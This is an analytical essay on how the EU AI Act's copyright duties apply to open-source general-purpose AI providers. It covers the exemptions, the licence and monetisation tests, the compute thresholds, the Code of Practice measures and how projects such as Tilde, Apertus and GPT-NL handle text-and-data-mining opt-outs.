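# Copyright duties of open-source general-purpose AI providers under the EU AI Act

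## What open-source providers are excused from, and why the copyright duties remain

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence and entered into force on 1 August 2024. One chapter covers general-purpose AI models. These models can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and familiar examples are the large language models behind chatbots. The chapter's duties fall on the provider, the person or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name.

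Anyone can download, run, alter and pass on an open-source model without paying. The Act excuses providers of these models from much of the paperwork it requires for closed models, but not from the two duties that concern copyright. They must still have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content they used for training.

### The rule and its exemption

*Article 53* of the Act places four duties on providers of general-purpose models:

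- (a) Technical documentation. The provider records how it trained and tested the model and how the model performed in evaluations, keeps the file current, and hands it over on request to national authorities or to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.
- (b) Documentation for downstream providers, the companies that build the model into their own AI systems. They need enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do.
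- (c) A copyright policy, above all for identifying and complying with rightsholders' opt-outs.
- (d) A public summary, "sufficiently detailed", of the content used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

Article 54 adds a fifth duty for providers based outside the EU, who must appoint a representative inside it.

Articles 53(2) and 54(6) exempt open-source providers from duties (a) and (b) and from appointing a representative. To qualify, a provider must use a licence that allows access, use, modification and distribution without payment, and must publish the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), its architecture and information on its use. The exemptions do not apply if the model carries systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models. The Act presumes systemic risk if training used more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can designate other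 models.

| Duty | Closed model without systemic risk | Open-source model without systemic risk | Open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Technical documentation | Yes | No | Yes |
| (b) Documentation for downstream providers | Yes | No | Yes |
| (c) Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| (d) Public summary | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU representative (providers outside the EU) | Yes | No | Yes |
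| Risk assessment, incident reporting and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

None of the duties in the table apply to most small models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set an indicative test for a general-purpose model, which is that it was trained with more than 10^23 operations and can generate language, or images or video from text. That is roughly the compute needed to train a model with a billion parameters on a large dataset. The Commission changed the figure after a public consultation. Several of its earlier reference examples were models below 10^23 from academic groups and research non-profits, and it considered them unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover.

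Most people who adapt someone else's open model also have none of these duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they become providers only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Even then, their copyright policy and summary only have to cover the data they added.

The European Copyright Society's *Copyright and Generative AI* (2025), an opinion by a group of copyright scholars, counts the exemption from documentation duties among the few real concessions the Act makes to open source. It finds the exemption's practical effect unclear because the Act's idea of open source, unlike the usual definitions, excludes any form of monetisation.

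### Dates, and the 2026 amendments

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers for breaches since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so an open model from 2024 may still lawfully have no summary of its training content.

The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, amended the AI Act but left Articles 53 and 54 unchanged. Its amendments to the Act go in order of article number and skip from Article 50 to Article 56. The change to Article 56 concerns codes of practice, the voluntary codes through which providers can show compliance. The Commission can no longer turn such a code into a Union-wide rule by formal act, though providers may still rely on a code that it has assessed as adequate. The Omnibus's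 long postponements, to December 2027 and August 2028, apply to high-risk AI systems, and the dates for general-purpose models are unchanged.

### Text and data mining, and the opt-out

Both remaining duties depend on the 2019 Copyright Directive. Training a model involves copying texts, images or recordings, and EU law generally requires the rightsholder's permission to copy a protected work unless an exception applies. The Directive contains two exceptions for text and data mining, which it defines broadly as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data to generate information, such as patterns and trends.

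Article 3 of the Directive permits research organisations and heritage institutions to copy works for scientific research. Article 4 permits anyone to copy for any purpose, including commercial ones, unless the rightsholder has opted out by reserving its rights. Rightsholders often do this through robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner lists what automated crawlers should not access. After an opt-out, a developer who would otherwise rely on Article 4 needs a licence. Rightsholders cannot opt out of Article 3. Both exceptions require lawful access to the work and cover only copying and extraction. As the European Copyright Society points out, they do not cover making works available to the public or what a finished model generates.

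Lawyers have argued over whether training a generative model counts as text and data mining at all, since legislators wrote the exceptions before ChatGPT. The European Copyright Society thinks it does, at least for parts of the process. Keller (2023), in *A first look at the copyright relevant parts*, expected the AI Act to end the dispute, because Article 53 refers directly to the opt-out in Article 4. But in September 2024 the European Writers' Council's *EWC contribution to the AI Office consultation* (2024) still maintained that neither exception applies to training general-purpose AI. The text of the Act supports Keller's view, because a duty to honour opt-outs from Article 4 would be odd if Article 4 had never covered training.

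The border between the two exceptions matters especially to open source because non-profits build many open datasets. LAION, a non-profit research organisation, compiled a huge collection of image-text pairs that was later used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. In September 2024, the Hamburg District Court ruled in a dispute over a LAION dataset, which contained only information about where to find works, not the works themselves. The European Copyright Society worries that commercial providers will use material mined under the research exception to avoid the opt-outs that bind anyone relying on Article 4.

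### How the compromise came about

The Commission's original proposal for the AI Act covered only high-risk AI systems, so an open model in a public repository fell outside it unless someone built the model into such a system. In 2023, the European Parliament's version placed duties on "foundation models", the term then in use, and denied them the exemption it offered to other open-source components. It also required providers to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary of the use of copyrighted training data".

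Open Future, Creative Commons, EleutherAI, GitHub, Hugging Face and LAION replied in July 2023 with a joint paper, which Open Future's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* (2023) introduced. The full paper, EleutherAI's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, proposes a baseline of transparency, data governance, technical documentation and risk assessment for every foundation model, including open ones, and heavier duties only for models in commercial deployment or above some threshold. The objections were practical. A volunteer project has no staff to run a quality management system, and it often trains on a borrowed computing cluster, so it cannot log resource use. It may also have no legal existence, so it is hard to assign anyone the duty to keep documents for ten years. EleutherAI itself was a group of volunteers for nearly three years before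 it became a legal entity.

The clearest statement on copyright from this side is the *CC and Communia Statement on Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2023), published on 23 October, the day before a round of negotiations. In it, Creative Commons and the public-domain association Communia supported more openness about training data, including data not under copyright. They welcomed the idea that developers should disclose their copyright compliance policies. They opposed a list of every item in the training set, which they considered impractical and unnecessary for honouring opt-outs. They also wanted lighter burdens for small firms, non-commercial developers and open-source models.

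Rightsholders, by contrast, were pressing for stricter rules. On 19 October, organisations of writers, publishers and booksellers protested that developers had used millions of books without permission, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Writers Plead for Transparency Obligations on Generative AI* (2023). A month later, some fifteen creators' organisations asked for a rule requiring those who deploy AI systems to prove that the systems had been trained lawfully, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, fifteen creative industry organisations want stricter provisions on system transparency*.

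The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023. The summary now had to cover all training content, copyrighted or not. Keller called this a clear improvement, since sorting protected works from public-domain ones would have been unworkable. Under a new recital (one of the numbered explanations that precede a law's articles), the summary was to be comprehensive in scope but not technically detailed, so a provider could name the main data collections and describe the rest in prose. The duty to have a copyright policy was largely new. Open-source models without systemic risk gained their exemption from technical documentation, even though the six organisations had offered it as part of their baseline.

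Creative Commons was pleased on the whole in *On Openness & Copyright, EU AI Act Final Version*, its reaction that December. It welcomed the "breathing room" for open-source developers and the move from individual works to sources, and recalled that it had never sought blanket exemptions. Its only serious copyright concern was that the compromise applied the copyright policy to any model on the EU market, wherever the training took place. It feared that this would make the most restrictive rules the world's standard. The final Act is, if anything, slightly stricter than the December draft that Keller quoted. It replaced "respect" for opt-outs with "comply with" and dropped "where applicable" from the reference to state-of-the-art technologies. When Parliament approved the Act in March 2024, a broad coalition of rightsholders welcomed the vote in a statement published by the Italian producers'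 association APA (2024).

### Why open weights do not settle the matter

The European Commission gives two reasons for the exemption, both taken from recital 102 of the Act. Open models contribute to research, innovation and growth, and a provider who publishes the weights, the architecture and information on use has already made the model highly transparent, which reduces the need for documentation duties. Under recital 103, providers who charge for the model do not qualify for the exemption.

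The transparency argument does not cover training data. Recital 104 keeps the copyright duties for this reason, and the Commission's Guidelines repeat that an open release "does not necessarily reveal substantial information on the data used for training", nor how the provider complied with copyright law. This is correct as a matter of engineering, because a model's weights are a long list of numbers, and nobody can tell from reading them which works were used in training. The open-source organisations had made much the same point in their joint paper. Source code is usually enough to explain what an ordinary program does, but inspecting a finished AI system does not readily reveal its training data.

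The argument would justify more duties than the Act imposes on open-source providers. The technical documentation they may skip also includes information on training data, an overlap that Keller noticed in 2023. So does the file for downstream providers, which they may also skip and which covers the type of data, its provenance and its curation. Open weights disclose none of this information. The public summary is therefore the only account of training data that the Act requires from an open-source provider, and it is less detailed than what regulators can demand from the maker of a closed model.

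### A model whose training data is public

Some providers do publish everything. EleutherAI released The Pile, a thoroughly documented 800-gigabyte training corpus, along with the code and the models trained on it. BigScience, a research collaboration of more than 1,200 people, released its multilingual model BLOOM with a search engine for the training data. Research models may fall below the Commission's compute threshold, but a larger successor with equally open data could exceed it.

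The summary serves little purpose for that model. A novelist could search the corpus for her own book, while a summary that names the main collections would only let her guess whether it was included. EleutherAI and its co-signatories describe a similar use of open data. When the Lensa photo app produced sexualised pictures of women, a reporter traced the behaviour to specific images in LAION's dataset. The provider must still publish the summary, because nothing in Article 53(2) depends on whether the data is open.

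However, a published corpus shows only what the provider copied, not whether it was entitled to copy it. A news article in a dataset carries no record of whether the publisher had opted out on the day of the crawl, whether anyone checked, or whether the copy came from a lawful source. The European Copyright Society argued in January 2025 that the summary should include how and when the provider respected opt-outs, since otherwise the duty would lose much of its practical effect.

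This is a better argument for the copyright policy than for the summary. If the summary mainly describes data sources, a provider that has published its whole corpus would be repeating what anyone can already see, except where the summary also covers opt-outs. The case for keeping the requirement is that it takes such a provider very little work. Keller noted that narrative accounts of data sources were already common practice in open-source AI, and Hugging Face's *Open Source Developers Guide to the EU AI Act* tells developers that they probably follow many of the required practices already.

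Excusing providers from the summary if they publish their training corpus could also reward them for copyright infringement. The text and data mining exceptions do not cover making works available to the public, so a provider needs some other permission to post a corpus full of copyrighted books. Publishing a list of links, like LAION's, reduces that problem, but links go dead and pages change, and the list then no longer shows what went into the model.

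### Should open source be exempt from the copyright duties too?

The argument for a wider exemption is that the copyright duties are disproportionate for small providers. Creative Commons and Communia warned that heavy burdens on small and non-commercial developers would leave AI in the hands of a few rich companies. A volunteer project has no legal department, and a policy that tracks opt-outs across the web takes continuing work, unlike a document written once. An exemption also wouldn't legalise anything, because, as Keller observed, whoever operates in the EU must respect its copyright law whether or not the AI Act says so. An open-source provider who ignored an opt-out would still face a lawsuit. Even so, the organisations that spoke for open source in 2023 asked for a lighter version of these duties, not their removal.

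Rightsholders are concerned with being able to sue. To do so, an author has to know that a developer used her work, and usually only the developer knows. The March 2025 coalition statement published in European Visual Artists' *Joint statement by a coalition of authors, performers and other rightsholders* (2025) describes the two duties as tools the Act gives rightsholders to exercise and enforce their rights. An earlier coalition letter, in GESAC's *AI Act and use of copyright-protected content in AI systems*, went further than the Act eventually did. GESAC, a federation of authors' societies, co-signed the letter, which was written during the 2023 negotiations. The signatories wanted detailed records of every protected work and of the basis on which the developer had obtained it, and a legal presumption that the developer had used the work if those records were missing.

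That letter calls for the same rules for all AI systems available in the EU and does not mention open source. The signatories feared "AI laundering", in which a developer trains a model where the rules are lax and then brings it to Europe. An exemption for open models would create a similar route, since a company could release an undocumented model under a free licence and then build its commercial products on it. For an author, the licence on the finished model makes no difference to the copying that produced it.

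The rightsholders have the stronger argument because of how the Act divides enforcement. Under the European Union's *Recital 108*, the AI Office checks whether a provider has a policy and a summary, but does not go through the training data work by work. Rightsholders still have to enforce copyright itself under ordinary copyright law, and they need evidence to do so. Removing the duties for open-source providers would take away information that rightsholders will not get from the weights or the AI Office. But a summary that names only the main data collections does not give a single author much evidence either, as rightsholders know. In July 2025 the EPC's *Joint statement by a broad coalition of rightsholders* (2025) expressed dissatisfaction with the Commission's code of practice, Guidelines and template. By January 2026 the campaign had moved on to new legislation. GESAC's *European Parliament's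 Committee calls for legislative intervention to protect authors' rights* (2026) applauded a report in which Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee called for targeted EU law on transparency and authors' rights, covering all generative AI services.

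## Which models count as open source

The open-source test determines whether a provider must complete the other paperwork in addition to meeting the two copyright duties. The Act states the test in one sentence, and the European Commission explains it in paragraphs 76 to 92 of its Guidelines. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the Act, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the Guidelines.

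### The licence

The licence must give everyone the right to access, use and modify the model, and to distribute it with or without changes. If any of these rights is missing, the provider loses the exemption. Access must be free, though the provider may verify users' identities for safety or security, as long as it does not discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin. The licence may also require users to credit the authors and keep the copyright notice.

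The Commission gives examples of terms that disqualify a licence:

- limits to research or non-commercial use
- a ban on distributing the model or its components
- a duty to obtain a further licence once the number of users passes a threshold
- separate commercial licences for particular uses

Common permissive software licences should qualify as open source under the Act. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025), a community guide on Hugging Face, says Apache 2.0 and MIT should.

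Meta's Llama models do not count as open source under the Act, although anyone can download them and Meta calls them open source. In April 2025, a cross-party group of members of the European Parliament complained to the Commission about Llama's licence terms, in a letter available as the Open Source Initiative's *Mislabelling of Open Source AI and consequences for enforcement* (2025). Meta forbids developers to use Llama to train other AI systems, and anyone whose Llama-based system becomes highly successful must negotiate a special licence. In July 2025, the Commission listed such success thresholds among the terms that disqualify a model. The community guide classes Llama 3-8B as not exempt.

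### Safety restrictions and share-alike terms

The Guidelines are inconsistent about restrictions on use. Under paragraph 80, a licence should allow use "without any restrictions" except those that ensure attribution and distribution under the same or comparable terms. Under paragraph 84, it may also forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restriction is proportionate and based on objective, non-discriminatory criteria. Paragraph 84 is best read as a narrow exception to paragraph 80, since it would otherwise have no effect. The community guide gives much the same interpretation.

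It is unclear how narrow the exception is. A ban on using a model to develop biological weapons would surely qualify. A long acceptable-use policy is more doubtful, because it may forbid many uses that endanger nobody. According to Gizmodo's *What Does Open Source AI Actually Mean*, Llama's licences prohibit uses that might break various laws or cause harm. Meta could at least try to defend that clause under paragraph 84, but not the ban on training other models, which protects its business rather than the public.

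The other inconsistency concerns share-alike (copyleft) terms, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to use the same licence. A provider that chooses these terms should still keep the exemption, because paragraph 80 accepts them and paragraph 84 mentions them among the ordinary terms of open-source licences. Under paragraph 82, people who modify a model should be able to release the result on different terms, "including closed-source proprietary terms", which copyleft forbids. However, the same paragraph makes an exception for any restriction that paragraph 80 permits.

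### Monetisation

A provider can have a suitable licence and still lose the exemption by making money from the model in the wrong way. The Commission counts all of the following as monetisation:

- free academic use combined with payment for commercial use or for use above a certain scale
- support, training or maintenance that users must buy to get access, or paid services without which the model would not work
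- hosting the model only on the provider's own platform, where users pay or see paid advertisements
- collecting personal data as a condition of access or use, unless this serves only the model's security and brings no commercial gain

The provider may sell optional support, extensions and premium versions, as long as the free model stays usable without them. Transactions between microenterprises do not count as monetisation. Under recital 103 of the Act, uploading a model to an open repository does not count either.

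The consultancy inno3 argues in *Open Source and AI* that it is still unclear whether a model counts as open source when a company builds a business around it, for instance by selling hosting or API access. The Guidelines are clearer about paid hosting, which disqualifies a model only if the provider offers the model nowhere else. A harder case is a company that releases a model under a copyleft licence and sells a second licence to customers who want to keep their modified versions closed. Commercial users can still get the model for free, so this differs from the Commission's example of dual licensing, but the Commission also mentions any "comparable approach", which might cover this case.

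GPT-NL, a Dutch language model, is a clear case of monetisation. Its code is open source, but the model comes with either a free research licence or a paid commercial one. According to Drabczyk and Tarkowski (2026), in *Copyright challenges in open-source AI development in the European Union*, the developers chose paid commercial licences to fund further development and because they assume that Dutch antitrust law would not let them put a publicly funded model on the market for free. TNO, a research organisation, is building GPT-NL with the Netherlands Forensic Institute and the IT cooperative SURF, on a public budget of €13.5 million. Five organisations began testing a beta version in February 2026, and the developers planned a wider commercial launch for the second half of the year, according to Computer Weekly's *Netherlands moves GPT-NL from lab to live*.

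This arrangement fails both the licence test and the monetisation test. TNO also uses a "controlled licence" for the weights so that it knows who uses the model and can tell them about changes. This may be a third problem, because any personal data TNO collects this way would serve a purpose beyond security.

GPT-NL's developers also treat rightsholders unusually well. They train only on openly licensed text and material obtained through agreements, so they do not rely on the text and data mining exceptions. According to a GPT-NL presentation, half of the revenue from commercial licences goes to the owners of the data. If GPT-NL counts as a general-purpose model, its developers will still have to produce more documentation than a company that trains on scraped web pages and releases the weights under Apache 2.0, because the exemption depends on openness towards the model's users, not on the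 treatment of authors.

### What the provider must publish

The provider must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, in enough detail for others to run, modify and distribute it. According to the Commission, the information on use must cover at least the model's inputs, outputs, capabilities and limitations. It should also explain what others need to integrate the model into an AI system, such as instructions, tools and infrastructure.

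The list does not include the training data, or the code that processed the data and trained the model. This is the main difference from the definition of open-source AI by the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software. Wolters Kluwer's *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0* finds that, training data aside, the Initiative's definition tracks Article 53(2) rather closely. With the Guidelines added, there are more differences:

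| | Commission's test | Open Source Initiative's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and architecture | Public | Public |
| Code for data processing and training | Not required | Complete source code |
| Training data | No information required | Full description, with sources for all data that others can obtain |
| Share-alike terms | Allowed | Allowed |
| Safety restrictions on use | Allowed if proportionate | Not allowed |
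| Monetisation | Strict separate test | No separate test |

The Open Source Initiative requires developers to describe their training data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The description must cover where the data came from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it. A model with an Apache 2.0 licence, public weights and secret training data therefore passes the Commission's test but fails the Initiative's. When volunteers tested the draft definition, EleutherAI's Pythia and the Allen Institute's OLMo passed, while Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed, according to the Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*. BLOOM would probably have passed with a different licence.

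### How open-source advocates responded

The Commission gave the advocates what they wanted on commercial restrictions. After the Guidelines came out, the Open Source Initiative's director and its EU policy analyst argued in Amsterdam that limits based on user numbers or commercial use contradict both the spirit of open source and the reasons for regulatory exemptions (Open Source Initiative, *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev*, 2025). Mozilla's *The EU's AI Act at One Year* (2025) presented a developer guide, with a flowchart, that draws on the Guidelines.

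The two definitions disagree on safety restrictions. Rule 6 of the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) forbids a licence to exclude any field of use, such as business or genetic research. The Initiative had already opposed early drafts of the Code of Practice that would have made acceptable-use policies compulsory. It argued in *Ensuring Open Source AI thrives under the EU’s new AI rules* that this requirement would have forced developers to choose between the Code and open source, and that the policies would be unenforceable because users can ignore them or remove restrictions. The third draft, in March 2025, made the policies optional. Paragraph 84 also makes safety restrictions optional, so a provider can satisfy both definitions by leaving them out.

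The advocates won no concessions on training data. The members of Parliament had complained that companies that call their models open source also withhold information about the data, so small firms building on these models cannot assess the risks of bias or copyright infringement. The Initiative still rejects the term "open source" for models with only open weights, and inno3 calls the Act's definition minimalist and an invitation to "open washing".

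The best defence of the Commission is that it had little choice, because Article 53(2) lists what a provider must publish, training data is not on the list, and guidelines cannot add a condition to a law. All providers must also publish a summary of their training data, so an open-source provider cannot keep its data entirely secret.

Requiring developers to publish the data itself would also go too far, and even the Initiative does not ask for it. The text and data mining exceptions do not let developers redistribute the works they copy, and patients may agree to have their records used for training but not published. The Initiative also thinks that requiring fully open data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. These are good reasons to withhold a dataset, but weaker reasons to withhold a description of it, which is what small firms need. The members of Parliament therefore have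 a good point, but their objection applies more to the Act than to the Guidelines. *Europe and Open Source AI* (2026) proposes getting around the problem by making the Initiative's definition the minimum for EU funding.

### The compute thresholds, with examples

The rest of the classification depends on the two compute thresholds: 10^23 operations for a general-purpose model and 10^25 for systemic risk, which ends the exemption. For large language models in which every parameter processes every token (a word or piece of a word), the Commission accepts a simple estimate:

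training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. About two are used to make the prediction, and about four to work out how to correct the parameter.

SmolLM3 is a small model with 3 billion parameters. Its developers trained it on 11.2 trillion tokens, as they explain in Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025):

6 × (3 × 10^9) × (11.2 × 10^12) ≈ 2.0 × 10^23

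That is twice the threshold for a general-purpose model. Further training on about 240 billion tokens, for longer texts and for reasoning, also counts but adds only 2%. The Commission also accepts a calculation that multiplies the number of chips by running time, peak speed and the share of that speed achieved. Hugging Face used 384 H100 chips for 24 days, which gives 3.9 × 10^23 at the 50% utilisation the Commission assumes in its own examples. The real utilisation was probably nearer 25%, but SmolLM3 is above the threshold either way. Its licence is Apache 2.0, according to *SmolLM3 3B*, litert-community's page for a converted copy. Hugging Face is therefore exempt from the documentation duties and has only the two copyright duties. Because it released the model in July 2025, it has until August 2027 to meet them.

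Apertus, a Swiss model from EPFL, ETH Zurich and the national supercomputing centre, is much larger. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, give 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens for the bigger of its two versions:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 6.3 × 10^24

Apertus's training compute is 63% of the systemic-risk threshold. Its developers released the models, training code and data preparation scripts under permissive licences, so Apertus qualifies for the open-source exemption. The exemption also means the developers do not have to appoint an EU representative, which they would otherwise need because Switzerland is outside the EU.

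A longer training run could take that away. A model of the same size would reach 10^25 operations after about 24 trillion tokens, and the Commission's examples include small models trained on 36 trillion. The provider would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will reach that threshold. It could argue that the model is not among the most advanced of its time, but the additional duties would apply while the Commission decided.

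Some open models fall outside the Act regardless of compute. The Act does not apply to models that researchers develop and use solely for scientific research, and a provider places a model on the market only if it supplies the model in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not it charges. According to the community guide, EU product guidance generally excludes occasional supplies by hobbyists and charities, but non-profits can count as commercial, depending on the case. The research exclusion would be hard to claim for Apertus, since Hernández-Cano and colleagues present the model as a basis for others to build on.

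### Modified models

Under the Commission's indicative limit, a developer who adapts someone else's model becomes a provider only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the developer retrains all the parameters, the number of parameters cancels out of the formula, and the limit is a third of the original training tokens. That is about 3.7 trillion tokens for SmolLM3 and 5 trillion for Apertus. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far fewer. Hugging Face's own supervised fine-tuning of SmolLM3 used about 8 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the original training. The projects most likely to exceed the limit are those that continue a model's general training on large amounts of text in another language, as the Slovenian GAMS project does.

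If the developer neither knows nor can estimate the original model's training compute, the limit drops to a third of 10^23 operations, or a third of 10^25 if the original model has systemic risk. For a 70-billion-parameter model without systemic risk, the limit falls from trillions of training tokens to about 79 billion. A company that publishes a model's weights but conceals how much data it used can therefore leave people who adapt the model with legal duties they would otherwise have avoided.

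A modifier who becomes a provider can use the open-source exemption on the same conditions as any other provider, unless the original model has systemic risk, in which case the modified model also has systemic risk. The modifier's copyright duties cover only the data it added, but the original provider's duties have no such limit. The Commission treats any further training a provider does on its own model as part of the same model's lifecycle, so the copyright policy also applies to that training, however small.

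## The copyright policy

The Act says little about what a copyright policy must contain. Article 53(1)(c) mentions only that providers must identify and comply with opt-outs, "including through state-of-the-art technologies".

The copyright chapter of the voluntary Code of Practice gives the details. A signatory can still infringe copyright, because courts decide infringement under ordinary copyright law. Signatories also remain responsible for checking how each member state has implemented the opt-out.

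### The Code's five measures

A signatory must write its policy down in a single document that covers all its general-purpose models. It must keep the document up to date, follow it, and make someone responsible for it. The Code encourages providers to publish a summary but does not require them to.

Under the second measure, on lawful access, signatories that crawl the web must not get around paywalls or other technical barriers. They must also avoid websites that courts or public authorities in the European Economic Area recognise as persistent copyright infringers on a commercial scale. This duty does not cover a pirate library that no court or authority has ruled against.

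The longest part covers opt-outs by rightsholders. Signatories' crawlers must obey robots.txt. Signatories must also honour other machine-readable signals, such as metadata in an image file, if a standards body has adopted them, or if rightsholders use them widely and the interested parties have agreed on them in EU-level talks. Signatories publish information about their crawlers and let rightsholders subscribe to updates.

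The fourth measure covers what the model generates. Providers of closed models must prohibit copyright-infringing uses in their terms, while open-source providers only have to alert users to the prohibition in the model's documentation. This avoids a conflict with the open-source test, under which a ban in the licence might count as a restriction on use.

All signatories must also take "appropriate and proportionate" technical measures to stop their models from reproducing training content in an infringing way. This is harder for open models. A company that hosts its own model can filter its output and improve the filter when someone finds a gap. Anyone who downloads an open model's weights can run the model without a filter, and the provider cannot recall the weights. An open-source provider therefore has to do most of this work before release, through its choice of training data and training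 method.

Finally, signatories name a contact point and accept electronic complaints from rightsholders, including collecting societies. They must deal with complaints diligently and within a reasonable time, unless a complaint is manifestly unfounded or repeats one they have already answered. Where the Code calls for proportionate measures, it allows for the provider's size, but it does not list what a small provider may leave out.

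### How one developer did it

The Latvian company Tilde makes TildeOpen, an open-weight model for 34 European languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis et al., 2026) reports that the model has 30 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens. The Commission's formula puts its training compute at 3.6 × 10^23 operations, well above the threshold for a general-purpose model.

Tilde did not crawl the web itself. Most of its text came from large web datasets that others had compiled, including HPLT, FineWeb 2 and MADLAD-400. It also used collections of public-domain and permissively licensed material, such as the Common Pile. Tilde relied on the compilers of these datasets to have checked for opt-outs.

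It did remove documents from blacklisted domains, which Bergmanis and colleagues present as consistent with the Code's rule on pirate sites. This filtering only loosely matches the rule, because the blacklists they describe target disinformation, fabricated news and other harmful content, and a site can infringe copyright without appearing on any of them.

Tilde took more care to limit memorisation, which is when a model learns a text well enough to reproduce it. The developers removed duplicates. They repeated text in smaller languages to make up for its scarcity, but capped the repetition at 2.5 times, citing earlier research that puts the risk of memorisation at three to four repetitions.

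They then tested the model on 965 documents from the last part of its training data, giving it the first half of each and comparing its continuation with the real second half. On average the two had little wording in common. Fifty-one documents, mostly translations and computer code, showed substantial overlap, though some overlap is likely in such texts even without memorisation. One was an Estonian medical text that had appeared three times in the Estonian data, twice in the translation data, and again in other languages, so the cap had evidently failed for a text that entered through several datasets.

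The test is useful, but its sample of 965 documents is small and may easily miss the texts that websites copy most often, such as famous song lyrics. A model is most likely to memorise these texts.

### Relying on someone else's crawl

Many open-source developers are in Tilde's position. Their data comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit that regularly copies a large part of the web and gives the archive away, or from datasets that others have made from that archive.

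The Code's measures on lawful access and opt-outs apply only to providers that crawl the web or have someone crawl it on their behalf. Common Crawl doesn't crawl for any particular developer, so a developer who downloads its archive could sign the Code and have very little to do under these two measures. But the Code expressly leaves copyright law on third-party crawls unaffected, and the developer still needs a separate legal basis for the new copies it makes when it downloads and processes the archive.

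Common Crawl follows robots.txt, but this misses some opt-outs. A developer interviewed by Drabczyk and Tarkowski pointed out that some pages entered the archive before the opt-out rules existed, and that a text may lose its opt-out when another site copies it. Robots.txt also blocks crawlers by name, so a newspaper that blocks only OpenAI's crawler has not blocked Common Crawl's.

Developers can remove some opted-out content from older crawl data themselves. OpenEuroLLM, a European consortium, went back through such data and removed domains whose robots.txt refused access. The Swiss developers of Apertus likewise applied robots.txt exclusions to data from earlier crawls. Reservations in a website's terms of use are much harder to deal with. One interviewee said that filtering them out would consume a significant part of the project's computing budget.

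### Which exception open-source projects use

These interviews come from the June 2026 study that Drabczyk, of the Polish foundation Centrum Cyfrowe, and Tarkowski, of Open Future, prepared for Communia. They conducted eight in-depth interviews covering seven projects:

| Project | Training text | Exception | Opt-outs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEuroLLM | Existing web crawls and machine translations | Article 3 | Respects them voluntarily |
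| GAMS (Slovenia) | Web crawls, public-domain works, publishers' material | Article 3 | Not stated |
| Repository of climate publications | Its own crawl | Article 3 | Respects them voluntarily |
| PLLUM (Poland) | Web crawls, open and licensed texts | Article 4 | Must respect them |
| SOOFI (Germany) | Cleaned web crawls, open and licensed texts | Article 4, after starting with Article 3 | Must respect them |
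| Pleias (France) | Openly licensed texts | None | Not needed |
| GPT-NL (Netherlands) | Public-domain and licensed texts | None | Not needed |

PLLUM's members are all research institutions, so they could have used the research exception in Article 3. They chose Article 4 because they intended the model for businesses too. SOOFI switched to Article 4 for much the same reason. OpenEuroLLM must also allow commercial use, as a condition of its EU funding, but it still relies on Article 3. Respecting opt-outs anyway is sensible, because if a court ever rejects its reliance on Article 3, the consortium will already have met the main extra condition of Article 4.

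Developers who rely on Article 4 must check for opt-outs, and Drabczyk and Tarkowski note that these developers are also not allowed to keep the data once the mining ends. This is inconvenient for a team that wants to correct or extend its model later.

GPT-NL uses a little data from Common Crawl, but only pages that declare one of two very permissive licences. Its team checks by hand for pages where the licence covers only a picture. The team left out Wikipedia because the site's share-alike licence might extend to the model. According to the study, this made the training data significantly worse.

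Eight interviews cannot show how common any of these choices is. The interviewers picked the projects deliberately and spoke to no rightsholders. One of their stated aims was to give policymakers arguments for defending the research exception. The study describes three projects as using that exception, but its analysis mentions only one. The study is more reliable on what each team did with its data than on what the law should be.

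### Why opt-outs satisfy nobody

The interviewees complain mainly that opt-outs have no standard form. An opt-out may be in robots.txt, in a website's terms of use or in the document itself, and these can contradict each other. Some teams check reservations by hand, although the law refers to machine-readable ones.

Opt-outs also cause problems for rightsholders. A website's operator controls its robots.txt, so a novelist cannot use it to opt out a copy of her book on someone else's site. Rightsholders complain that crawlers ignore opt-outs, which an individual author can hardly check. An opt-out comes too late for a model that already exists. A company can withdraw a closed model and train a new one without the disputed works, but thousands of people may already have copies of an open model.

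A shared signal for opting out of AI training may help with some of this. Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI announced plans to support it in late October 2026 (Cooper, *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, 2026). Kelley's draft, *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, lets a website set a rule in robots.txt for a purpose, such as AI training, instead of listing crawlers. It is one engineer's proposal and not yet an internet standard. OpenAI says in *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* that its participation is voluntary and that it will implement the signal in the coming months.

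Small developers could benefit more than large ones, because few website owners know the names of small developers' crawlers. But a developer that uses Common Crawl would still have to look for the signal in the archived robots.txt files, since a website owner might allow archiving but refuse training.

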